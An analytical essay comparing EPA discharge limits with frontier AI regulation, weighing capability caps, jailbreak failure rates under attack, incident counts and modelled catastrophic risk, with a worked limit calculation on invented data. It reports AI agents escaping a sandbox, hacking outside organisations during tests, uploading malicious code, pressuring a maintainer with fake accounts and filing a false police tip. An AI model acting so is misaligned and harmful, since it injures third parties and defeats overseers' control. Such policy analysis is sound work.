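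The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as a check on compliance with the law's framework requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. In terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, audits raise the expected penalty for ignoring a costly plan because they make this harder to hide. They do much less to correct a weak plan. In the hypothetical example above, an auditor could confirm that the second company had followed its framework exactly, even though its threshold was 100 times looser than its competitor's.

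An Illinois state agency must also list any federal rules on incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers could then satisfy the state's requirements by complying with those rules.

### Federal action and proposals

The federal government has intervened in model releases more directly than any state. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI later wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

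If that is right, these interventions don't fit any of the three kinds of rule, because a developer cannot find out in advance what it must do or achieve. The nearest equivalent in water law is a permit writer using best professional judgment to set limits for a single plant. But the permit writer must consider factors listed in the law and write the resulting limits into a permit.

Congress has been considering a more formal system. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have required large developers to hire federally licensed verification organizations to audit them (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the congressional draft because it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models.

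The two representatives then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports it, describes two levels of scrutiny. A large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own published framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge every six months whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. When King wrote, the bill was before two House committees.

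The bill would require a judgment of adequacy, which none of the state laws does, but it would not define adequacy with a number. The Department of Commerce would set the standards for verifiers, and each verifier would decide what is adequate for the client that chose it. Two verifiers could therefore apply different limits to similar models.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Such a standard would extend management duties nationwide without adding a limit.

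ARI's blueprint goes further, proposing binding federal minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Each framework would cover five areas, including weapons, hacking and loss of control, and would state thresholds "in terms of model behavior or evaluation results". Federal teams would also test the models. ARI proposes no numerical thresholds, but a regulator with these powers could set them, for example by refusing any framework that allowed more than a stated share of attacks to succeed.

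### Who is covered and what is limited

| Rule or proposal | Main testing duty | Kind of rule | Numbers that decide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools" | Prescribed technique for the meter, with the details left open | Over 10²⁵ training operations (presumption) |
| EU Code of Practice | Run state-of-the-art evaluations and proceed only if the developer finds the risk acceptable | Mostly a management duty | Same as Article 55 |
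| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework with the developer's own thresholds | Management duty | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California, "in detail" | Management duty | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Management duty with an outside check | Nearly identical definitions |
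| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Have a licensed verifier judge whether practices are adequate | Management duty with an outside judgment | Over 10²⁶ operations; top tier also needs over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years |
| ARI blueprint (proposal) | Meet federal minimum standards and undergo government testing | Management duty with a binding minimum | At least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly training costs |

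The numbers in the last column determine who has to comply. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations does not in itself violate SB 53. Similarly, EPA's threshold of four million gallons a day for scrubber wastewater determined which set of limits applied to a plant but did not itself limit arsenic.

The California and New York laws also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition identifies the risks that a framework has to address but doesn't set a limit on harm. Neither law sets a probability of such an incident at which the developer has to stop. Other numbers set deadlines, fines or minimum levels of effort.

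Legislators have planned for some of these numbers to go out of date. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The review covers only those definitions, so it would not change how safe a model has to be.

The EU Code's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model comes closest to a numeric limit on models. A developer picks a reference model that was on the market before the Code appeared or has passed the full risk assessment. If the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer has no other reason to expect more risk, the developer can skip some steps, including outside evaluation. For example, if the reference model scored 40 percent on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, a new model could qualify only if it scored 40 percent or lower.

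Like an effluent limit, that threshold comes from the measured performance of a real product. But exceeding it only triggers the full assessment, and the developer can still release the model. The benchmarks also measure the model's capabilities instead of how well its safeguards work, and the reference model need not be the safest available.

King's suggested changes to the FRONTIER Act concern coverage too. The bill lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that found a way to build an equally capable model with less computing could escape the law. King suggests that a model should also count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any one of several benchmarks that the Department of Commerce chooses. The department would then have to approve tests, specify how to run them and keep them current. It would have to do the same things to set a limit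 on harm, so fixing the coverage problem would give the government part of what it needs for an official way to measure harm.

### Why management duties dominate

In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law therefore requires developers to have such a framework, but it doesn't set a level of safety that the framework must achieve.

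There are also good arguments for management duties. Coglianese and Crum favour them because AI is too varied for fixed barriers, and a developer usually knows more about its own model than a regulator does. A duty to plan can cover a danger that nobody has yet learned to measure, whereas a limit on arsenic does not control bromide. King adds that technical criteria written into statute would soon become misguided or stop applying. The model might no longer be the right thing to regulate if the risk came mainly from how customers modified and used it.

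King's objection is strongest against numbers that only Congress can change. The Clean Water Act leaves the numbers to EPA, which can revise them by regulation. But many of EPA's limits have gone decades without revision, and an AI limit could become useless within months. Delegating the number to an agency therefore answers King's objection only if the agency revises it much faster than EPA does. In the EU, the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* also calls harmonised standards "technology-neutral and performance-based", though it concerns high-risk AI systems and not the frontier-model duties in Article 55.

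ARI's main objection to the present laws is that none requires a developer's practices to be adequate for the risks. It says all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments in the past two years, with no external standard to stop them. ARI is largely right about the state laws, which allow a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The objection is less accurate for Europe, where signatories of the Code must find the risk acceptable before proceeding and justify that finding to the AI Office, but the developer still writes the test of acceptability. ARI also said that no existing proposal required adequate practices. The FRONTIER Act comes close to being an exception, although King describes no penalty for a company whose practices a verifier finds inadequate.

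Defenders of management duties can reply that regulators don't yet know what numerical limit to set, much as Schuett and colleagues argued that evaluation was too immature for detailed rules. EPA's method partly answers this objection. EPA based its selenium limit on what two bioreactors achieved, and an AI regulator could similarly start from what the best safeguards in use achieve, without first deciding how many successful attacks society can tolerate.

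But EPA had hundreds of selenium readings, taken by comparable methods, and legal power to demand more. AI regulators have much less to work with. The EU is best placed because the Code requires developers to give the AI Office all relevant evaluation results, an account of how they tested the model and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Developers must also compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model, which resembles EPA's comparison of treated and untreated wastewater. The weakness is that each developer still chooses its own tests.

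The US state laws produce less evidence. California requires only summaries of results, and New York dropped its requirement to keep records detailed enough for tests to be repeated before that requirement took effect. If developers never have to produce comparable results, regulators still won't be able to derive a numerical standard, and the lack of one will continue to look like a reason for management duties. New York may be able to fix this without new legislation, because the amended RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

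## What could count as a measurable discharge from an AI model

EPA's method needs a quantity to limit. For a coal plant, that might be the micrograms of arsenic in each liter of water leaving a pipe. For a frontier model, a regulator could choose among at least five quantities: how capable the model is, how often its safeguards fail under attack, how often it causes harm in use, how many incidents people report, and how likely experts think it is to cause a catastrophe.

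### Six tests

Arsenic suits a numeric limit for six reasons. It comes from an identifiable source, it has a unit of measurement, and laboratories measure it by an agreed method. Plants can take enough readings for statistical analysis. More arsenic generally does more harm, and a plant can reduce its discharge by changing what it does.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list similar conditions for drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator deals with an identifiable product, usually a molecule, and knows most of what could go wrong with it. Liver damage, for example, has established measurements, and side effects are often common enough in trials for standard statistics to work. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits this system poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. A discharge limit requires less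 than drug approval because it needs only one measurable quantity, not a judgment of the whole product.

No published scheme grades AI quantities against the six tests, so the grades below are judgments.

| Candidate | Leaves an identifiable source | Has a unit | Agreed method | Frequent enough | Tracks harm | Developer can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Only by building a weaker model |
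| Safeguard failures under attack | Yes | Yes, if the effort is fixed | Not yet | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Harm per million uses | Yes, on hosted models | Yes | No | Only for common harms | Yes | Yes |
| Reported incidents | Partly | Partly | No | Rarely | Partly | Yes, but also by looking less |
| Modelled risk of severe harm | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the model is right | Partly |

### Capability and the perplexity proposal

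In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's main monitoring technique, which is to read a model's written reasoning. On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check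 compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and during pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next token. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each point in a text of *N* tokens, then:

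log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss, and lower is better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that its models gave the right token rose from 37 percent to about 45 percent. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, where that probability would be about 50 percent.

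Perplexity has some of the qualities of a good measure. Every token in the test text provides a data point, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It can also show changes in the rate of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in about eight months.

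There is no agreed method yet for measuring how well a model predicts text. OpenAI tested its models on text held back from its own codebase, which outsiders don't have. Scores from different developers also aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total log loss of 800. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, they score 0.80 and 0.62 per token. Extra tokens lower the score much as diluting wastewater helps a plant meet a concentration limit, and the solution is similar. A regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters on the page, which is the same for every developer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could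 fairly easily build a shared test dataset.

In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on December 4 and offered to work on shared measures, but named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Anthropic calculates. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a tightening limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes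 that OpenAI's data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A cap on loss would have done little to slow progress in that period.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by retraining the model to recover hidden abilities. They are less sure about subtler changes, such as a new training objective, which a developer might make for good reasons.

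Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are less precise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses four measures of capability, including the length of task that a model can complete half the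 time and an index that combines benchmark results. Such an index can rank models, but its points can't be compared as ratios the way micrograms can. For example, o3's score of 149 doesn't mean that it is 17 percent more capable than a model that scores 127.

Training compute is easier to count, but it may be an even worse proxy. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that figure includes everything the state laws count, those models fall below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

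### A stock held on site

Measuring a model's capability, even perfectly, is more like measuring the chemicals in a plant's tanks than what leaves its pipe. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, which the article describes as Anthropic's strongest released model. The public can't use any of the three, so much of what they could do stays inside the company.

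US law treats stored chemicals separately from discharges. Under the Clean Air Act, a facility with more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine in a process must have a program to prevent and respond to accidental releases. The threshold triggers this management duty without capping the amount of chlorine, and the computing thresholds in AI laws work the same way.

A stock can still be dangerous, because someone may steal it, it may escape, or its owner may use it to build something more dangerous. Constantin reports that an AI agent at OpenAI got out of its sandbox, an enclosed computer environment used for training, and that in September the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that after training a frontier-advancing model, developers wait before using it to build stronger AI. That would control how a company uses its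 stock rather than how much it holds.

Larsen and colleagues warn that developers under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit loosened or a developer broke it, capability could jump back close to its earlier trend. They still think the limit would do more good than harm, especially with a competent third party to judge compliance, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

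EPA's method couldn't supply a capability limit, because it starts from the plant that removes the most pollution while still making its product. For an AI developer, capability is the product, and the "best performer" would be whoever built the weakest model. OpenAI's proposed limit would depend on how well people can monitor a model, so it resembles a standard based on acceptable risk. There may be a good case for such a limit, but the number couldn't be derived from the industry's best practice.

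### Safeguard failures under expert attack

The failure rate of safeguards is much closer to what EPA measures. It measures what gets past the treatment, and a developer can lower it without making the model less useful for ordinary work.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger published measurements. Anthropic tested filters that screen what users type and what a model produces, using 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts against a Claude model. The filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The sample is large enough that the margin of error on the lower figure is only about 0.4 percentage points.

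The margin of error covers only those 10,000 prompts, however. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge. The two results are compatible because the first is the success rate of a fixed set of attacks, while participants in the challenge could learn from their failures.

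Skilled attacks are better measured by the share of attack teams that succeed within a fixed budget, such as 40 hours for two specialists with stated tools, than by the percentage of attempts that succeed. The percentage is the wrong unit because an attacker may fail 999 times and then find a method that works on almost every later request. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would make that model look safe even though its safeguards no longer worked. If, hypothetically, 3 of 20 teams succeeded against one model and 12 of 20 against another, the results could be compared, which two developers' percentages usually can't be. A sample of 20 teams would still leave a wide margin of error.

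The rate of successful jailbreaks tracks harm only partly, since a jailbreak may yield instructions that are wrong or already available in a library. A developer could also get a perfect score with a model that refuses every question, so the regulator would have to measure wrongful refusals too. Both problems are manageable. The larger difficulty is that attacks improve, while a fixed test gets easier to pass each year as developers train against it.

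### Harm in actual use

Counting harmful outputs or unauthorized actions per million uses would come closest to sampling wastewater at the outfall, because it covers what the model does to people. Developers that host their own models already have the records needed for this count.

AI developers publish little that could support a limit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but that figure describes what users bring to the model. OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the model responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the type of conversation. A limit would need the actual rate of such responses, rather than the relative reduction, and a definition of a bad response that every developer shared.

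The rate of harmful outputs also depends on which uses are counted. If a model produces 10 harmful outputs in a million uses, the developer can halve the rate by adding a million trivial uses, such as automatic email subject lines, without reducing the number of people harmed. A regulator could instead count harmful outputs per million risky requests, or limit the total number of harmful outputs.

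The number of incidents counted in a discharge rate depends on who looks for them. Several developers learned in 2026 that their models had entered other organizations' computers during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

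These disclosures don't support a ranking of developers. They count four incidents for Anthropic but three companies for Google and one for Meta, and the developer that searches its records hardest will find the most. Anthropic's four also exclude a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. On October 9 Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one of them, according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, which Anthropic detected and reported two months later.

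The number of known cases grew between September and October partly because people looked in more places. A limit on that count would reward a developer for not looking. Wastewater law avoids this by requiring plants to sample on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The AI equivalent would be to log every action an agent takes outside its own environment and have an independent reviewer read a random sample. The reviewer could then estimate a rate that didn't depend on how hard the developer looked.

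### Proving that a failure is rare

Random samples work well for common failures and badly for rare ones. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

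If a model completes n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. A bound of 1 percent therefore takes 300 trials without a failure, 0.1 percent takes 3,000, and one in a million takes about three million. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.74, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim.

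EPA could work with 398 selenium readings because each one recorded an amount. Even a low reading helps show how much the discharge fluctuates and how close it comes to the limit. But a trial in which a model does nothing wrong provides almost no evidence of how close the model came to misbehaving.

Three million trials are feasible for short questions, which a computer can ask and grade, but harder for agents. If each trial takes 10 minutes, a developer running 1,000 copies of the model at once would need about three weeks. Grading is a bigger obstacle. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one harmless trial in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check, and one that misses half of the real failures would double the upper bound on the failure rate to two in a million.

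Trials must also be independent, and test questions rarely are. If a tester writes 3,000 scenarios and runs each 1,000 times, the test has three million trials but only 3,000 situations. If the model never fails, the tester can conclude that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 situations like these would make it fail regularly. The result can't support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate in situations the tester never thought of. It is also weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

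Even a rate of one in a million may be too high. A service that handled a billion requests a day would produce 1,000 failures daily. That might be acceptable for mild failures, which the developer could measure directly in its traffic. It would not be acceptable for help with a biological weapon, and no practical sample of ordinary use could show that the rate of such failures was low enough. Attack testing partly solves this problem by making failures common enough to count, but it is only an indirect measure of failures in real use.

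### Reported incidents

Incident reports record harm that has already happened and require no testing. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, up 56 percent from the year before, using a public database that relies heavily on news coverage. The figure covers every kind of AI, from deepfakes to self-driving cars. It can't show whether AI became more dangerous per use, because AI use and journalists' interest also grew.

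The incident reports that California already requires, and that New York will require from January, should be more consistent, but any one developer will probably have too few serious incidents to compare. A rise from two incidents one year to four the next could easily be chance. A count also gives the same weight to a false police tip and a stolen database. And a limit on reported incidents would penalize developers that report honestly, since the easiest way to meet it is to investigate less.

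Reports are more useful as a check on the other measures. If people use a model to commit serious crimes after it passes its attack tests, the tests are flawed.

Some harms never produce an incident. Miranda Bogen's essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of a hiring system that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower. No single ranking looks worth reporting, but the effect on those people accumulates over years, like repeated low doses of a chemical. A regulator would find this pattern by comparing outcomes across thousands of candidates, which is easier for a narrow system like this one than for a general-purpose model.

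### Modelled risk of severe harm

People care most about the probability of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4 percent if governments and developers also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests suggested that a model reached it while the study was under way.

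These estimates can help a government decide which safeguards are worth paying for, but they would be unenforceable as a legal limit. By the same arithmetic, it would take 200 years without such an epidemic to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk was below 1.5 percent. The estimates also cover the whole world, and nobody can measure one developer's share of the risk.

Bogen's essay is about this kind of uncertainty, which chemical regulators have dealt with for fifty years. In the 1970s, several US agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about how to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people. Suppose a dose of 100 units causes cancer in 1 in 100 people. A dose of 1 unit would cause cancer in 1 in 10,000 if risk is proportional to dose, but in no one if doses below 5 units are harmless.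 Regulators can't tell from the high-dose data which assumption is right.

In 1983 a National Research Council report known as the Red Book divided risk assessment into four stages: identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, estimating exposure and characterizing the overall risk. It also separated all four from the decision about how much risk to accept. Bogen wants the same separation for AI, because without it a developer can choose an evaluation that makes its release decision look like a scientific finding. The Red Book's separation made disagreements clearer, but it didn't end them or protect the science from politics. Bogen cites a May 2025 order in which the president, offering no supporting evidence, told the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk.

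A limit based on available technology avoids the dose-response argument, but someone must still decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Bogen's argument counts against any scheme that sets a technical number without making that decision explicit.

She cautions that small adjustments can change how safe a model is, a caveat that applies directly to a discharge limit. She adds that the list of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation doesn't change, while new AI models keep appearing. A laboratory can test for arsenic the same way for decades, but a developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to retest it after each update.

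### When there is no pipe

All measures of a model in use assume that the developer hosts it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer can't see how people use those copies, filter their output or withdraw them. Users can undo the model's refusal training with a modest amount of further training, so the failure rate of its original safeguards is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

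Releasing a model's weights is more like selling a chemical than discharging one, because the whole stock leaves the site at once and what happens next depends on the buyers. Governments usually handle such cases by restricting the product, as they did with lead in gasoline. For open weights, a regulator could measure what the model can do after a skilled team has spent a fixed budget trying to strip its safeguards. This would measure capability, which does leave the source when weights are released. The regulator would have to apply the limit before release, because problems found later could not be repaired.

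Some harms also have more than one source. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that an attacker can split a harmful task between two models. A capable, well-guarded model solves the difficult parts, which look harmless on their own, and a weak model without safeguards does the rest. Each model could meet its own limit while the combination causes harm, much as several plants can comply with their permits and together still pollute a river.

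Testing a model together with common tools and freely available weaker models would catch some of these cases. But a new open model from one company could then make another company's product fail a test it had passed the month before, which raises the question of who is responsible. A discharge limit could still work for hosted models if the test used a fixed list of companion systems, with changes announced in advance, but the newest combinations would then need some other rule.

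## Deriving a numeric limit for AI safeguards: a worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to limit how often attackers can get help with chemical or biological weapons from a model that its developer hosts. The regulator would cap the failure rate of the model's safeguards under attack. Following EPA's method, it would derive the cap from the performance of the best safeguard system the industry can afford. No regulator appears to have tried this. Published results are good enough to choose a system but not to calculate a limit, so the calculation below uses invented data.

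### Choosing the model technology

Anthropic's classifiers, the AI systems that filter its models' conversations, are the best-documented candidates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early prototype that bounty hunters attacked for more than 3,000 hours without getting detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version cut the success rate of machine-generated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent and refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than an unfiltered model. It added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

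*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. It counted a serious failure when an attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious failures | Attack queries | Failures per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
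|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both sides together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Check on the model's internal signals, then a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system is the natural choice. It has the lowest failure rate, and it adds less than 1 percent to running costs if the first system added about 24 percent, as Sharma and colleagues' version did. It refuses slightly more harmless requests than the two systems above it in the table, but EPA's factors allow that trade-off.

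The evidence that the last system is the safest is weaker than it appears from the table. If the first and last systems were equally robust, the last would still have this small a share of their 14 combined failures about 15 percent of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving attackers sample questions with the scoring guides.

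The attacks must also be strong enough to test the safeguard, just as EPA needs enough pollutant in the untreated wastewater. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16 percent. Refusal training cut that to 14 percent, an input filter to 2 percent, and both filters together to 0.5 percent. The 0.5 percent therefore partly reflects weak attacks. A regulator can fix this by counting only attacks that work on the unprotected model, as Sharma and colleagues did for their machine-generated set.

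### The calculation

Cunningham and colleagues give only one overall result for each system, and EPA needed at least three readings to estimate a variability factor in 2015. Suppose instead that a regulator commissions five rounds of 1,000 attacks on the chosen system and counts 2, 3, 4, 4 and 7 failures. These figures are invented. Their logarithms have a mean of 1.302 and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.4585, and EPA's lognormal formulas give:

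long-term average = exp(1.302 + 0.4585²/2) ≈ 4.1 per 1,000

variability factor = exp(2.326 × 0.4585 − 0.4585²/2) ≈ 2.6

limit = long-term average × variability factor ≈ 10.7 per 1,000

The limit is about 50 percent higher than the worst round because it estimates the level that 99 rounds in 100 would stay under, and five rounds are unlikely to include one that reaches it. The worst round, with 7 failures, is only at about the 92nd percentile of the fitted curve.

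EPA tolerates a gap between the average and the limit because it expects plants to aim for the average. A developer might deliberately let failures rise toward the limit, because loosening its filter's adjustable threshold would reduce complaints about refusals. If its average doubled to about 8 failures per 1,000, it would still pass roughly four rounds in five. A second, lower limit on the average of several rounds, modeled on EPA's monthly limits, would address this. For four rounds, the same data give a limit of 5.9 per 1,000. A developer with doubled failures would exceed that about nine times in ten, so the second limit is good enough.

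A harder problem is that the variability factor may reflect chance rather than changes in the safeguard's performance. A competent laboratory that tests the same water twice measures nearly the same amount of arsenic, but a count of rare failures can vary widely by chance. If the true failure rate were 4 per 1,000 in every round, chance alone would give the counts a standard deviation of about 2. The invented counts have a standard deviation of 1.9, so they provide no evidence that the safeguard's performance varied.

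The limit therefore depends on the size of the test. With 10,000 attacks per round and the same steady safeguard, a 99th-percentile limit would be about 5.5 per 1,000. The regulator should write the size of a round into the rule and use a formula designed for counts. Rounds of 10,000 work for attacks that a computer can run and grade, but would be too expensive with skilled human attackers.

### When one failure is enough

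A 99th-percentile allowance suits arsenic because the harm depends mostly on the total dose. One day at 11 µg/L does little extra damage if the plant's average stays near 6. But if an attacker gets complete weapons instructions during a bad week, later good weeks don't undo the harm. An attacker can also keep trying. At 4.1 failures per 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

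Removing the allowance and setting the limit at the long-term average would not solve this. A developer that performed exactly like the model technology would fail about 41 percent of its rounds, and the law would still permit 4 failures per 1,000.

It makes more sense to weight failures by severity. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported one way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws. A simple count would give that failure the same weight as one that helped an attacker shut down a power grid.

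Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 already uses the scale's terms, reporting that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

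With a similar scale for biology, a regulator could apply the calculated limit to minor failures and allow no detected failures at the top level. EPA likewise set some of its evaporation limits at the lowest measurable level. But the scale's unit changes over time because it compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time of assessment. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a software flaw, would have scored highly in December 2021 but would score zero now that every scanner detects the flaw. The regulator would have to specify a comparison date each time it set a limit.

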